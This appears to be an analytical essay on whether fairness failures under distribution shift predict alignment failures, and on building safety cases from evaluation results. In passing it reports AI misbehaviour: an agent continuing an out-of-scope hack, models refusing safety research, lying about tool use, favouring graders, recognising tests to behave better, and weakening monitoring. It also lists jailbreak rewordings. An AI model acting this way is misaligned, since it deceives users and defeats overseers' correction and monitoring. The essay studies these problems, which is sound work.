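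*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) calls problems of fairness and bias "fundamentally alignment problems", because developers are trying to make a machine's decisions match a complex human goal. On this view, a fairness failure is already an alignment failure. But classifying fairness failures this way doesn't settle whether other alignment properties, such as honesty, hold under distribution shift any better than fairness does.

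*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier work for linking distribution shift to safety through informal analogies, and looks for mathematical links instead. It connects particular causes of shift with problems in security, fairness, trustworthiness and "democracy", meaning wider access to AI research. Alignment is not one of these four areas, so the step from fairness to alignment is still an informal analogy.

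### Failures that reveal what a model learned

A failure under distribution shift can be informative even when the model behaves exactly as before. The CoinRun agent ran right in both training and the test, and its failure is informative because an agent that went for the coin would have scored just as well in training and then succeeded in the test. This counts against what looks like a serious objection to premise 2: a fairness gap can change because a hospital starts to see milder cases, and a change in the patients is no evidence about what the model learned.

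A failure is due at least partly to what the model learned if a different model, equally good in the source, could have kept the property in the target. If no accurate model could have kept it, the failure reflects only the population.

Failures of the latter kind are easy to produce. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider the best possible model, which gives the true probability of the outcome for any inputs. Even this model will usually perform unequally across groups, because some groups contain more cases that are hard to judge. The paper examines six ways in which groups can differ, and optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of them.

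They also propose a check. The tester picks a variable that might explain the gap, such as the model's inputs, and reweights the whole population until that variable has the same distribution as in group a. The test statistic is then

T_a = score in group a − score in the reweighted population

If T_a is zero, the group's different mix of inputs is enough to explain its different score.

Suppose the best possible model is correct for 95 percent of patients with clear photographs and 70 percent of those with blurred ones, whatever their age. If 10 percent of younger patients and 50 percent of older patients have blurred photographs, the model's accuracy is 92.5 percent for the younger group and 82.5 percent for the older. Its accuracy is also 82.5 percent on a population reweighted to have 50 percent blurred photographs, so T_a for the older group is zero, and the 10-point gap between the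 groups comes entirely from how often their photographs are blurred.

Suppose a worse model is right about only 60 percent of patients with blurred photographs. The gap grows to 14 points (91.5 against 77.5 percent), but T_a is still zero because the model makes the same mistakes on young and old patients. Four points of the gap are now due to the model, and the check doesn't detect them. Pfohl and colleagues warn about this limitation. Their method can show that a difference in mix is enough to explain a gap, but not that a better model would have had the same gap.

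The best evidence about learned behaviour therefore comes from studies that held the cases fixed. The paired résumés in the hiring experiments differed only in signs of identity, and the retrained copies of BERT all rated the same sentences. The X-ray study partly qualifies too, because it tested many models on the same patients at each new hospital. The models with the smallest fairness gaps in Boston were often not the fairest at the new hospitals.

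Other results concern only rates in a population. For example, a demographic parity gap can change because a disease has become more common in one group, and the rate of stereotyped words can rise because more users ask for stories.

Some results bear on neither question. A gap may appear because doctors at the second site confirm their diagnoses by biopsy, or it may be within sampling error. Other fairness failures involve no shift. Hadshar describes a healthcare screening system from 2019 that predicted the cost of patients' care. Less money goes to Black patients' care because they have worse access to it, so the system rated them as less sick than White patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The developers had chosen the wrong target, which is certainly relevant to alignment but is not a case of a verified property failing to carry over.

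The skin model's gap in Colombia clearly measures a fairness failure, but it supports premise 2 less strongly than the smaller gaps in the hiring experiments do. So much changed at once between the United States and Colombia that nobody knows how well the best possible model would have done for older Colombians.

### Comparison with goal misgeneralization

The table compares two fairness failures with the standard example of goal misgeneralization.

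| | X-ray models | Hiring prompts | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers verified | Similar rates of missed disease across groups in Boston | Similar interview rates for paired candidates, with a simple prompt | High reward on levels with the coin at the right-hand end |
| What stayed intact | Which models were best at ranking ill patients above healthy ones | Probably the ability to assess a résumé, though the study did not measure it | Dodging enemies and reaching the end of the level |
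| What failed | Similar rates of missed disease | Equal treatment by race | Getting the coin |
| Whether a proxy was involved | Probably, such as signs of age standing in for disease | Unclear | Yes, running right |
| Whether the system acts towards an aim | No | Only loosely | Apparently, since a goal explains its path well |

In each case, the system kept some of its competence after the change but lost the desired property. A plausible common cause for the X-ray models and the CoinRun agent is that more than one rule fitted the training data, and nothing in the data favoured the rule the developers wanted.

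Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the case of a hospital with a new mix of patients. An agent in a maze needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. Only the proportions changed. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Collecting every key had been a good strategy when keys were scarce. A change in proportions can therefore expose a wrong aim as well as a fairness gap.

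Langosco and colleagues liken goal misgeneralization to classifiers' use of unreliable features. They add that a failure of skill and a failure of aim are hard to tell apart in a classifier. Hadshar gives the example of a model that learned to treat a ruler in a photograph as a sign of a malignant tumour. Such a model would misdiagnose patients whether it is described as skilled at the wrong task or unskilled at the right one.

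The distinction matters more for an agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a hypothetical agent that plans with two learned components, one to predict the results of its actions and another to score those results. Better predictions make the agent more competent, but if the scoring is wrong, they also make it better at achieving the wrong thing. A classifier can do no worse than give a wrong answer in each case, whereas an agent with a wrong aim can use its skills to do much more harm. This is why the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) puts more weight on harmful goals than on incompetence when it discusses distribution shift. Fairness failures give some evidence about whether a property will carry over, but almost none about how much harm will follow if it doesn't.

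Some fairness failures resemble misalignment more closely than others. *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) gives three signs that a system's bad output is due to misalignment and not to a lack of ability: good output would be no harder to produce than what the system already does, less capable systems sometimes behave better, or a small change to the prompt fixes the problem. The hiring models show two of these signs. Giving the same answer about two nearly identical résumés takes no extra skill, and the same models came close to doing so when the prompt left out the company text. The skin model shows none of the signs, so its failure may well be due to a lack of ability with unfamiliar cases.

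Dung uses a deliberately thin notion of a goal, under which a system has a goal if attributing it to the system helps predict what the system does. Anyone who wants evidence of a goal inside the system will find the parallel less convincing, but most examples of goal misgeneralization so far lack that evidence too. In 2023, Hadshar noted that all the known examples were demonstrations and showed only how the systems behaved, not what goal they had learned.

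Evidence of misalignment outside demonstrations has grown since then. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" and that its peers were doing it, and concluded that they should continue. This behaviour is plainly misaligned, but it is not clearly goal misgeneralization, because training may have rewarded finishing tasks by any means. Premise 3 is therefore well supported for small agents and plausible for large models. The best evidence for large models is still the experiment in which later versions of o3 increasingly favoured the grader over the user.

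### The argument from the easier case

Race and gender bias are relatively well understood, and developers have made them a priority. Karvonen and Marks argue from their hiring results that if ordinary details about a company are enough to bring these biases back, other biases that receive less scrutiny have probably survived too.

Their conclusion is about other biases, but the argument extends to alignment. Fairness is easier to check than alignment. Researchers had used paired applications to test employers for decades before anyone tried them on language models. Fairness also has exact definitions, and a tester can change a name and leave everything else alone. There is no equally simple way to vary whether a model is loyal to its users. If developers can't rely on a model's fairness, they should be less confident about its alignment.

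The argument from fairness to alignment has a weak point, because a property can be hard to measure and still be robust. Treating groups equally requires a balance across every kind of case, and almost any change can upset it. Refusing a certain kind of request may depend on a simpler rule. In the UK institute's sabotage study, for example, some Claude models refused to help with safety research, and this disposition, though a nuisance, carried over from the test scenarios to real work.

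It also matters that what failed in the hiring experiments was an instruction in the prompt, whereas developers mostly rely on training to align their models. Karvonen and Marks accept that targeted training might eventually remove some of the bias. The bias they found favoured Black and female candidates. Developers who worried mainly about the opposite bias may have overcorrected, or checked less carefully for this one, in which case the results are weaker evidence that a determined effort failed.

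The argument is more convincing as a point about detection. Researchers found the fairness failures because they could measure fairness in both settings. If an alignment property failed just as often, many failures would go unnoticed, so a short list of known failures is only weak evidence that failures are rare. This point supports premise 4 without assuming that alignment is as fragile as fairness.

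### Noise, model size and disputed definitions

A fairness gap is a difference between two estimates, so it is noisier than either of them. With 200 patients in each group and accuracy near 88 percent, the standard error of the gap between two groups is about 3.3 percentage points. The change in that gap from one hospital to another involves four estimates, so its standard error is about 4.6 points, and a change of less than about 9 points could easily be due to chance. Chance has an even greater effect on the largest gap among several groups. With four groups of this size, a perfectly fair model would show a largest gap of nearly 5 points on average.

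Noise can also make fairness look less transferable than it is. In the X-ray study, it would pull the correlations between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere towards zero, so some of the weak correlations may understate how well fairness carried over. Pfohl and colleagues leave separating sampling error from other causes to future work. But noise can't account for the largest failures, such as the gap in Colombia, and using the same résumés for every group removes much of the noise from the hiring results. The objection is a good reason to discount small changes in fairness. It is also a reason not to assume that an alignment property measured as a single rate will be as unstable as fairness.

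Another objection is that most of the failing systems were small and narrowly trained, as the medical classifiers, BERT and the CoinRun agent were. But GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were leading commercial models in 2025, also showed race gaps when the prompt included a company's text. Developers have since released much more capable models, and later audits found smaller gaps, although the largest audit used only one prompt.

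Whether greater capability helps probably depends on the cause of the failure. Dung points out that ChatGPT's false or offensive answers were partly a failure to generalize from the human feedback in its training, and that a more capable model might generalize better. But he also expects more capable systems to find more ways of earning reward without doing what their designers intended. So if a hospital model fails because its training included too few examples of some kinds of patients, a larger model with more data may well fix the problem. But if a system has learned to pursue something that merely correlates with the intended aim, greater capability could make the outcome worse.

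Measures of fairness also conflict with one another. In the clinic from the opening example, the model satisfied equalized odds exactly, but only 47 percent of the younger patients it flagged were ill, compared with 77 percent of the older ones. A doctor who trusted a flag equally in both groups would be mistaken. Pfohl and colleagues note that when an outcome is more common in one group, a model that predicts well for every group will generally violate equalized odds. They also stress that fairness depends on what happens to people when somebody acts on a model's predictions, so it is not an inherent property of the model. One could therefore argue that some "failures" show only that the researchers chose the wrong measure.

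Alignment has the same problem. Großmann uses the removal of bias from word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, as a small example of it. Researchers removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so they had to judge which associations were harmful. A developer who wants a model to follow human values has to make far more judgments of this kind, and deploying the model may change what people value. Großmann concludes from these and other difficulties that a developer can't verify alignment once and for all.

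That conclusion is reasonable for alignment with "human values" in general. It is less persuasive for narrow properties. Hardly anyone disputes, for example, that an agent should not report work it hasn't done, and Großmann allows that some targets can be specified explicitly, such as a list of actions an agent may take. He also recommends setting the target in advance, because almost any harmful result can look "unintended" afterwards. Setting it in advance helps with fairness too, where matched candidates like those in the hiring experiments leave little room to dispute which measure to use.

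### Systems that can recognise a test

Unlike a skin classifier, a language model can often distinguish tests from real use, which gives it another way to pass tests but fail in use. In this respect, the problem is worse for capable models than the fairness evidence suggests.

The ability doesn't require much sophistication. Ngo and colleagues cite an early example in digital organisms, which are simple self-copying programs that evolve inside a computer. The organisms evolved to detect when they were being evaluated, stop the unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards. Großmann reports a 2026 experiment in which fine-tuning language models on texts that describe evaluation procedures made them refuse harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. Knowledge about tests can apparently raise a model's safety score, though the experiment doesn't show how much of this happens in ordinary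 training.

Fairness failures could understate how often alignment fails to carry over, but noise and changes in the population also make fairness look more fragile than other properties. Nobody has measured the size of these opposing effects, so the frequency of fairness failures can't serve as either a lower or an upper limit on the frequency of alignment failures.

### Two successes with internal measures

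In both the X-ray study and the hiring study, methods that used the model's internals worked better than methods that relied on its outputs or prompts. X-ray models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer at new hospitals than models chosen for their small fairness gaps on the source data. In the hiring study, editing race and gender out of a language model's activations worked where instructions had failed. Karvonen and Marks suggest that such edits should carry over better than changes in wording because a model's internal representation of a concept tends to stay similar across many prompts.

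This could still be a coincidence. The X-ray researchers chose among finished models, while Karvonen and Marks altered a model's activations as it ran, so the two studies didn't really test the same method. Other results are also less encouraging. Karvonen and Marks cite Nguyen and Tan (2025), who tried to erase race from the activations of two small language models. This roughly halved the bias but generalized poorly to differently worded prompts. In another chest X-ray model, the layers that encoded race most weakly produced the largest gaps. And removing one model's "misalignment direction" from another made the second model's answers worse.

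In both successes, the researchers knew which information the model should not use, had labelled examples for locating it, and could easily read it from the model's activations. Internal methods may work fairly reliably when these conditions hold, but two studies are too few to establish that.

The conditions are hard to meet for alignment, because no one knows of a piece of information whose removal would make a model honest. The closest counterpart to race in a résumé is information about whether the model is being tested. A model without that information could not recognise a test and change its behaviour in response. Training models to discard it has reduced such failures in experiments. But detectors that use a model's activations to identify whether it is aware of being tested have performed poorly, so a developer would have trouble confirming that the information was gone.

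## Building a safety argument on evaluation results

Developers who expect good behaviour in tests to carry over to real use can set out their reasons in a safety case. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries with dangerous products later adopted them. Since 2024, AI companies and researchers have been adapting them to the most capable models.

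### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a claim about a particular system in a particular use, ideally one precise enough to be proved wrong. The evidence may include test results, design records and incident logs. The argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim, and the assumptions are what that reasoning takes for granted, such as that next month's users will resemble last month's. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram that splits the main claim into smaller ones until each has evidence to support it.

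It is easy to cite evidence for a safety claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published sketch that goes straight from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. A hospital would make the same mistake if it cited equal rates of missed disease in Boston as proof of equal rates among its own patients.

### A worked example: honest reports about tools

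Suppose a company wants to release a chat assistant that can search the web and run code. The company claims that the assistant will misreport its tool use in fewer than 10 of every 100,000 conversations in the first three months. A misreport is any statement to the user that contradicts the tool's log, such as an invented search result. This target is demanding, given that OpenAI's graders flagged GPT-5.4 for lying about tools in about 207 of every 100,000 replies.

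The company runs a deployment simulation that generates one new reply for each past conversation. Graders compare 120,000 replies with the logs and find no misreports. By the rule of three, the misreport rate is at most 2.5 per 100,000 replies, at 95 percent confidence. Conversations contain four replies on average, so the limit per conversation is up to four times as high, or 10 per 100,000. If the company had confused replies with conversations, it would have stopped at 30,000 replies, and its true limit would have been 40 per 100,000 conversations.

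Seven premises connect this result to the claim:

| Premise | Evidence it needs | Change that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Graders catch misreports | Tests on replies with planted misreports | The new model words its false reports differently |
| The replies are nearly independent | Counts of replies per user and per type of task | A few automated accounts produce much of the traffic |
| The simulator matches the real service | The current model's rates in both | A new tool or system prompt |
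| People outside the sample get similar replies | Some data from those people | Business customers connect tools of their own |
| People will use the new model as they used the old one | Traffic from a limited release | New abilities attract longer or harder tasks |
| The model doesn't behave better because it recognises the test | Experiments that change its awareness of being tested | A later version gets better at recognising tests |
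| The company doesn't change the model | Version records and a new test after each update | Retraining |

A small weakness in one premise can leave the claim unsupported. If the graders catch only 80 percent of misreports, the limit rises from 10 to 12.5 per 100,000 conversations, and the company needs 150,000 clean replies instead of 120,000. Graders can also flag honest replies by mistake. If they do this for one honest reply in 10,000, they will produce about 12 false alarms in this test, so somebody has to check every flag against the log.

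The simulator premise needs a safety margin. OpenAI's forecasts from recent private data were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, so a company using a similar method should aim for a limit below about 6 per 100,000. That margin would still not cover an error as large as the 21-fold one for calculator hacking.

Doubts about the individual premises also add up. If the company is 95 percent sure of each of the seven premises, and they are independent, it can be only about 70 percent sure that all of them hold. If one premise were false, the claim could still be true, but the test would no longer establish it.

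### Enough trials

Kaur sets three requirements for any inference from a safety test to behaviour in use: enough trials, test inputs that represent deployment, and robustness beyond the particular items in the test. Only the first is a matter of calculation. These are the numbers of independent trials, all without a failure, that different conclusions require:

| What the clean result should achieve | Rate of 1 in 100 | Rate of 1 in 10,000 |
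|---|---|---|
| Double the odds that the rate is half this high | 138 | 13,862 |
| Give a model at this rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 29,956 |
| Raise those odds tenfold | 458 | 46,049 |
| Raise those odds a hundredfold | 915 | 92,097 |

Which row applies depends on the costs of a mistake. Let L be how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and O₀ the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. The company should release the model only if the clean result multiplies those odds by no more than

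τ = 1 / (L · O₀)

If an unsafe release is 100 times worse than a delay and the odds start out even, τ is 1/100, so the company needs the number of trials in the last row. If earlier evidence had made the model four times as likely to be safe as unsafe, about 64,000 trials would be enough. A company eager to release could choose L and O₀ to reduce the number of trials it needs, which is presumably why Kaur wants developers to publish both.

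A rule that allows no failures also often rejects good models. A model that misreports in 5 of 100,000 conversations is well within the company's claimed limit, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 29,956 conversations without a misreport, and a 1 percent chance of completing 92,097. A larger test that allows some failures rejects good models less often. With 195,000 conversations and up to 12 misreports allowed, this model would pass about 81 percent of the time, while a model at the limit would pass less than 5 percent.

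Current public tests are far smaller. Kaur examined eight widely used collections, with between 250 and 2,100 items each. Seven have the 299 items needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. But a model that fails once in 10,000 times would still have an 81 percent chance of passing every item in the largest collection. Comparing two models takes more data. Testers need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the eight collections gave only a 15 to 59 percent chance. These figures reflect the collections' size, not their quality, since Kaur assumed the failure rates and two of the collections don't measure harmful replies.

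Better testers can partly make up for a small number of tests. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, an expert's attempt to provoke a failure succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful attempt multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts provide when the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the expert also succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, five unsuccessful attempts provide less evidence than that single attempt. Measuring these rates requires models known to be unsafe, and few laboratories report how often their testers succeed against one. For the claim about tools, such attempts would show whether somebody can provoke a misreport, but not how often ordinary users will encounter one.

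### Representative inputs and untested variations

Replies to old conversations meet the second requirement fairly well for an existing chat product. They are less useful for deliberate attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to check a test's prompts against.

To meet the third requirement, a model must do more than recognise familiar wording. Models that refused a direct request have given harmful answers when people put it in the past tense, translated it, encoded it or presented it as role-play. Kaur recommends reporting how consistent a model is across such rewordings, and how its results on known kinds of attack compare with those on new ones. The company with the chat assistant could vary how a tool fails, for example by having a search time out, return an empty page or lack permission. It could keep some kinds of failure out of training and use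 them only in the final test.

Companies rarely publish enough detail for readers to judge any of this. In a preliminary review of nine developers' documents, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials, and none reported with how correlated the trials were. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 lists four failures among 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of bad answers. The published rate of 1.2 percent is a share of prompts, so it isn't the rate of bad answers that users would see.

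### The level at which testers gathered the evidence

The company in the example tests its model together with the tools and instructions that users will get. Many alignment tests leave those out. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that every alignment claim should name the level of its evidence: the model's training, single responses to fixed inputs, longer interactions, or a deployed system with its users and oversight. They write

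B = f(M, S, C)

where B is behaviour in deployment, M the model, S the surrounding software and instructions, and C the context of use. In their example, two medical services use the same model. Asked about a drug interaction, one passes on the model's first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it commits itself. A test of the model alone can't distinguish the two services, although one is clearly safer.

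Vishwarupe and colleagues also had two trained coders score 11 published benchmarks on eight features of interaction. None of the benchmarks measured whether an answer helps the user check it, for instance by giving sources or stating its uncertainty. Only one gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the model works. In a separate experiment with 180 transcripts, prompting models to help users check their answers raised one model's score to the maximum and had no effect on another's. Developers therefore can't assume that a safeguard that worked with one model will work with its replacement.

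Tests of the model can still be useful under this formula. A company that controls S and knows C reasonably well can hold both fixed, as a good deployment simulation tries to do. But a company that sells access to a model for others to build on controls neither, so its customers would have to make the deployment part of the safety case.

Many tests are questionnaires that describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model what it would do. These are even further from deployment. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are evidence about agents only if we assume that a bare model's answers match its behaviour when it has tools, and that its behaviour in some situations matches its behaviour in others.

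One example questionnaire asks a model whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid replacement. The question explicitly states the replacement, the opportunity and the choice. A real agent in a company would receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office chat and an email about an upgrade. It would have to work out that the email concerned its own replacement, and nobody would offer it two options. Its inputs, possible actions, interactions with its environment and internal processing would all differ from those in the questionnaire. The questionnaire also relies on the model to predict its own behaviour and report the prediction truthfully.

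Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and accept that whether a model's answers match its actions is an open empirical question. Until somebody has shown a match for the behaviour in question, a safety case shouldn't count questionnaire answers as evidence of that behaviour. For example, a model's statement that it would never invent a search result shouldn't count towards the claim about tools.

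### Keeping the case up to date

Feakins and colleagues think that most safety cases for advanced AI start too late and stop too early. In their view, AI researchers argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engine makers test their engines against bird strikes, but the safety case for an engine also rests on design decisions made years earlier, and it stays open until the engine goes out of service. Engineers log hazards, assign somebody to deal with each one, and record the remaining risk. One critic used the term "shelf-ware" for a case that is written once for approval and then forgotten.

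For the chat assistant, this would mean recording how training rewarded honest reports of failed searches, what the developers did about known misreports, and which events would reopen the case. The last column of the table of premises already lists most of those events.

Engineers can calculate how well a thicker engine blade will withstand a bird strike, but nobody can calculate how a change in training data will alter a language model's rate of misreports. Records of careful design are therefore weaker evidence for a language model than for an engine, and the safety argument has to rely more on tests. Maintenance also matters more, because a developer can't work out from the design whether an update has made the model worse.

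### Practices from work on fairness

Researchers who found that fairness did not carry over have proposed several remedies, and some suit general-purpose systems better than others.

One practice is to use data from the setting where the system will be deployed. A hospital has a fairly well-defined patient population and can sample from it. For a chat assistant, the nearest equivalent is recent traffic, but that contains no examples of uses that only the new model makes possible. A general-purpose model is also deployed in thousands of settings, so the practice hardly works for it at all, though it does work for a bank's customer service assistant built on that model.

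Stating causal assumptions carries over better. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when selection bias makes a sample unrepresentative, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless the tester makes explicit assumptions about how the bias arose. OpenAI's simulations used only conversations from people who let the company use their data. Suppose the misreport rate is 5 per 100,000 among those people and 25 per 100,000 among everyone else. If everyone else makes up 30 percent of users, the overall rate is 11 per 100,000, and the company's claim is false. The company can't see the rate among everyone else, but it can state what it assumes that rate to be. A full causal graph like the one for the skin model is much harder to draw for a chat assistant, because nobody has a short list of the variables that shape a conversation.

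In local validation, each user tests a model on their own cases. Yang and colleagues advise this before any clinical use, and question whether a single model can be fair everywhere. An employer can do the same with a hiring assistant, since a few hundred paired applications will reveal a large bias. Local validation doesn't work for rare failures. A clinic with 2,000 conversations a month would need 15 months to collect 30,000, and the vendor would probably have updated the model by then. Pooling data from many clinics is quicker but can hide a bad site. If 99 clinics of equal size have 5 misreports per 100,000 conversations and one has 400, the average is still below 9.

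Yang and colleagues want hospitals to continuously monitor a model's overall performance, its performance within each group and patients' outcomes after release. This kind of monitoring also works well for other AI failures that are common and easy to recognise. In a service that checks a million conversations a week, a rise in misreports from 5 to 20 per 100,000 means 200 cases a week instead of 50. In one that checks 10,000, the same rise means two cases a week instead of one every two weeks, and the people monitoring it would need a month or more to be confident of the change.

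### Failures that go unnoticed or cannot be undone

According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, monitoring is meant to let providers learn from experience and correct problems in time. That assumes someone notices the failure while it can still be corrected. A user who receives an invented search result usually has no reason to complain. Deleted records may be impossible to recover, and the agents that weakened OpenAI's internal monitoring were interfering with the system meant to catch them.

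Developers can address the worry about unnoticed failures by searching for them instead of waiting for complaints. For tool use, they can compare the model's replies with logs that it can't edit. They can also show users the log beside the reply, so that a false report is visible at once. Feakins and colleagues describe the usual order in safety engineering, which is to remove the hazard if possible and otherwise make it less likely or less severe. A visible log reduces the hazard without removing it. This works well for misreports, because the log shows what happened, but poorly for subtly bad advice, which has no such record.

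Irreversible failures need a check before the harm occurs. A company can require a person's approval before an agent deletes files or sends money, which turns some accidents into near misses. But the person has to judge the action independently, and people in one hiring experiment followed a biased model's recommendations up to 90 percent of the time.

Releasing a model in stages limits how much harm can happen before anyone reacts. If an agent causes serious damage once in 100,000 tasks, a first stage of 10,000 tasks has about a 10 percent chance of including a case, while a full release of 10 million tasks would include 100 on average. But about nine times out of ten, the first stage will include no such case, and the company will go on to the next stage.

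Developers could instead monitor milder, more frequent failures that might share a cause with the serious ones. Kaur describes a similar practice in medicine, where a substitute measure counts as evidence about a patient's outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the relevant population. No one can confirm that minor failures predict a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so a low rate of minor misreports offers reassurance about moderate failures but little about extreme ones.

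These replies are not enough for the rarest and worst failures. Kaur concludes that if a harm is too rare for any feasible number of failure-free trials to count as evidence, the safety case has to rest on something other than benchmarks. Feakins and colleagues note that ordinary risk assessment, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, fails when the severity is practically infinite. They suggest the British rule that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop reducing a risk once the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. This doesn't really solve the problem, because almost no cost is disproportionate to preventing an unlimited harm. Somebody still has to decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable, which monitoring can't determine.

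### What laws and companies require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making the fairness practices compulsory. The European Commission's *Article 10* currently requires developers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of intended use. They must also state their assumptions about what the data represent and identify gaps in the data. *Article 72* requires them to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan. Neither article specifies how many trials to run or how large a fairness gap is acceptable.

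These duties are not yet in full force. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The technical standards are also late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

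One transitional rule fits poorly with the evidence on distribution shift. Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect must meet them only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The skin model's fairness failed in Colombia without any change to its design. A private clinic could apparently start using an older product on a new group of patients without triggering the requirements. More helpfully, the amendment published on EUR-Lex extends the option of real-world testing, with safeguards, to AI in regulated products, so a manufacturer could gather local evidence before a full release.

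Both articles also assume that a system has an intended purpose. A general chat assistant is usually not a high-risk system, so neither article would require its developer to defend a claim about tool use. Separate obligations cover general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament, the Commission has not yet requested standards for these models and refers companies to a code of practice instead.

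Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, did not require outside validation of clinical AI and relied on the maker's own assessment. They argued that their results cast doubt on such assurances.

Companies' commitments on advanced models are mostly voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how the companies plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in theirs, according to Feakins and colleagues. Both companies also tie stricter safeguards to higher levels of dangerous capability. Carmakers use comparable safety levels set by an international standard, whereas each AI company defines its own.

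Kaur compared Anthropic's policy and the testing programmes of METR and the UK's AI Security Institute with the three requirements for a sound inference. The policy and both programmes do more to check robustness beyond familiar test items than to ensure enough trials or representative inputs. Kaur proposes that developers register their target failure rates and decision rules before testing, that independent bodies keep some test items secret, and that outside evaluators judge whether a test's design can support the developer's claim. OpenAI took a step in this direction when it registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but registering a forecast does not commit a developer to withholding a model if the forecast is bad.
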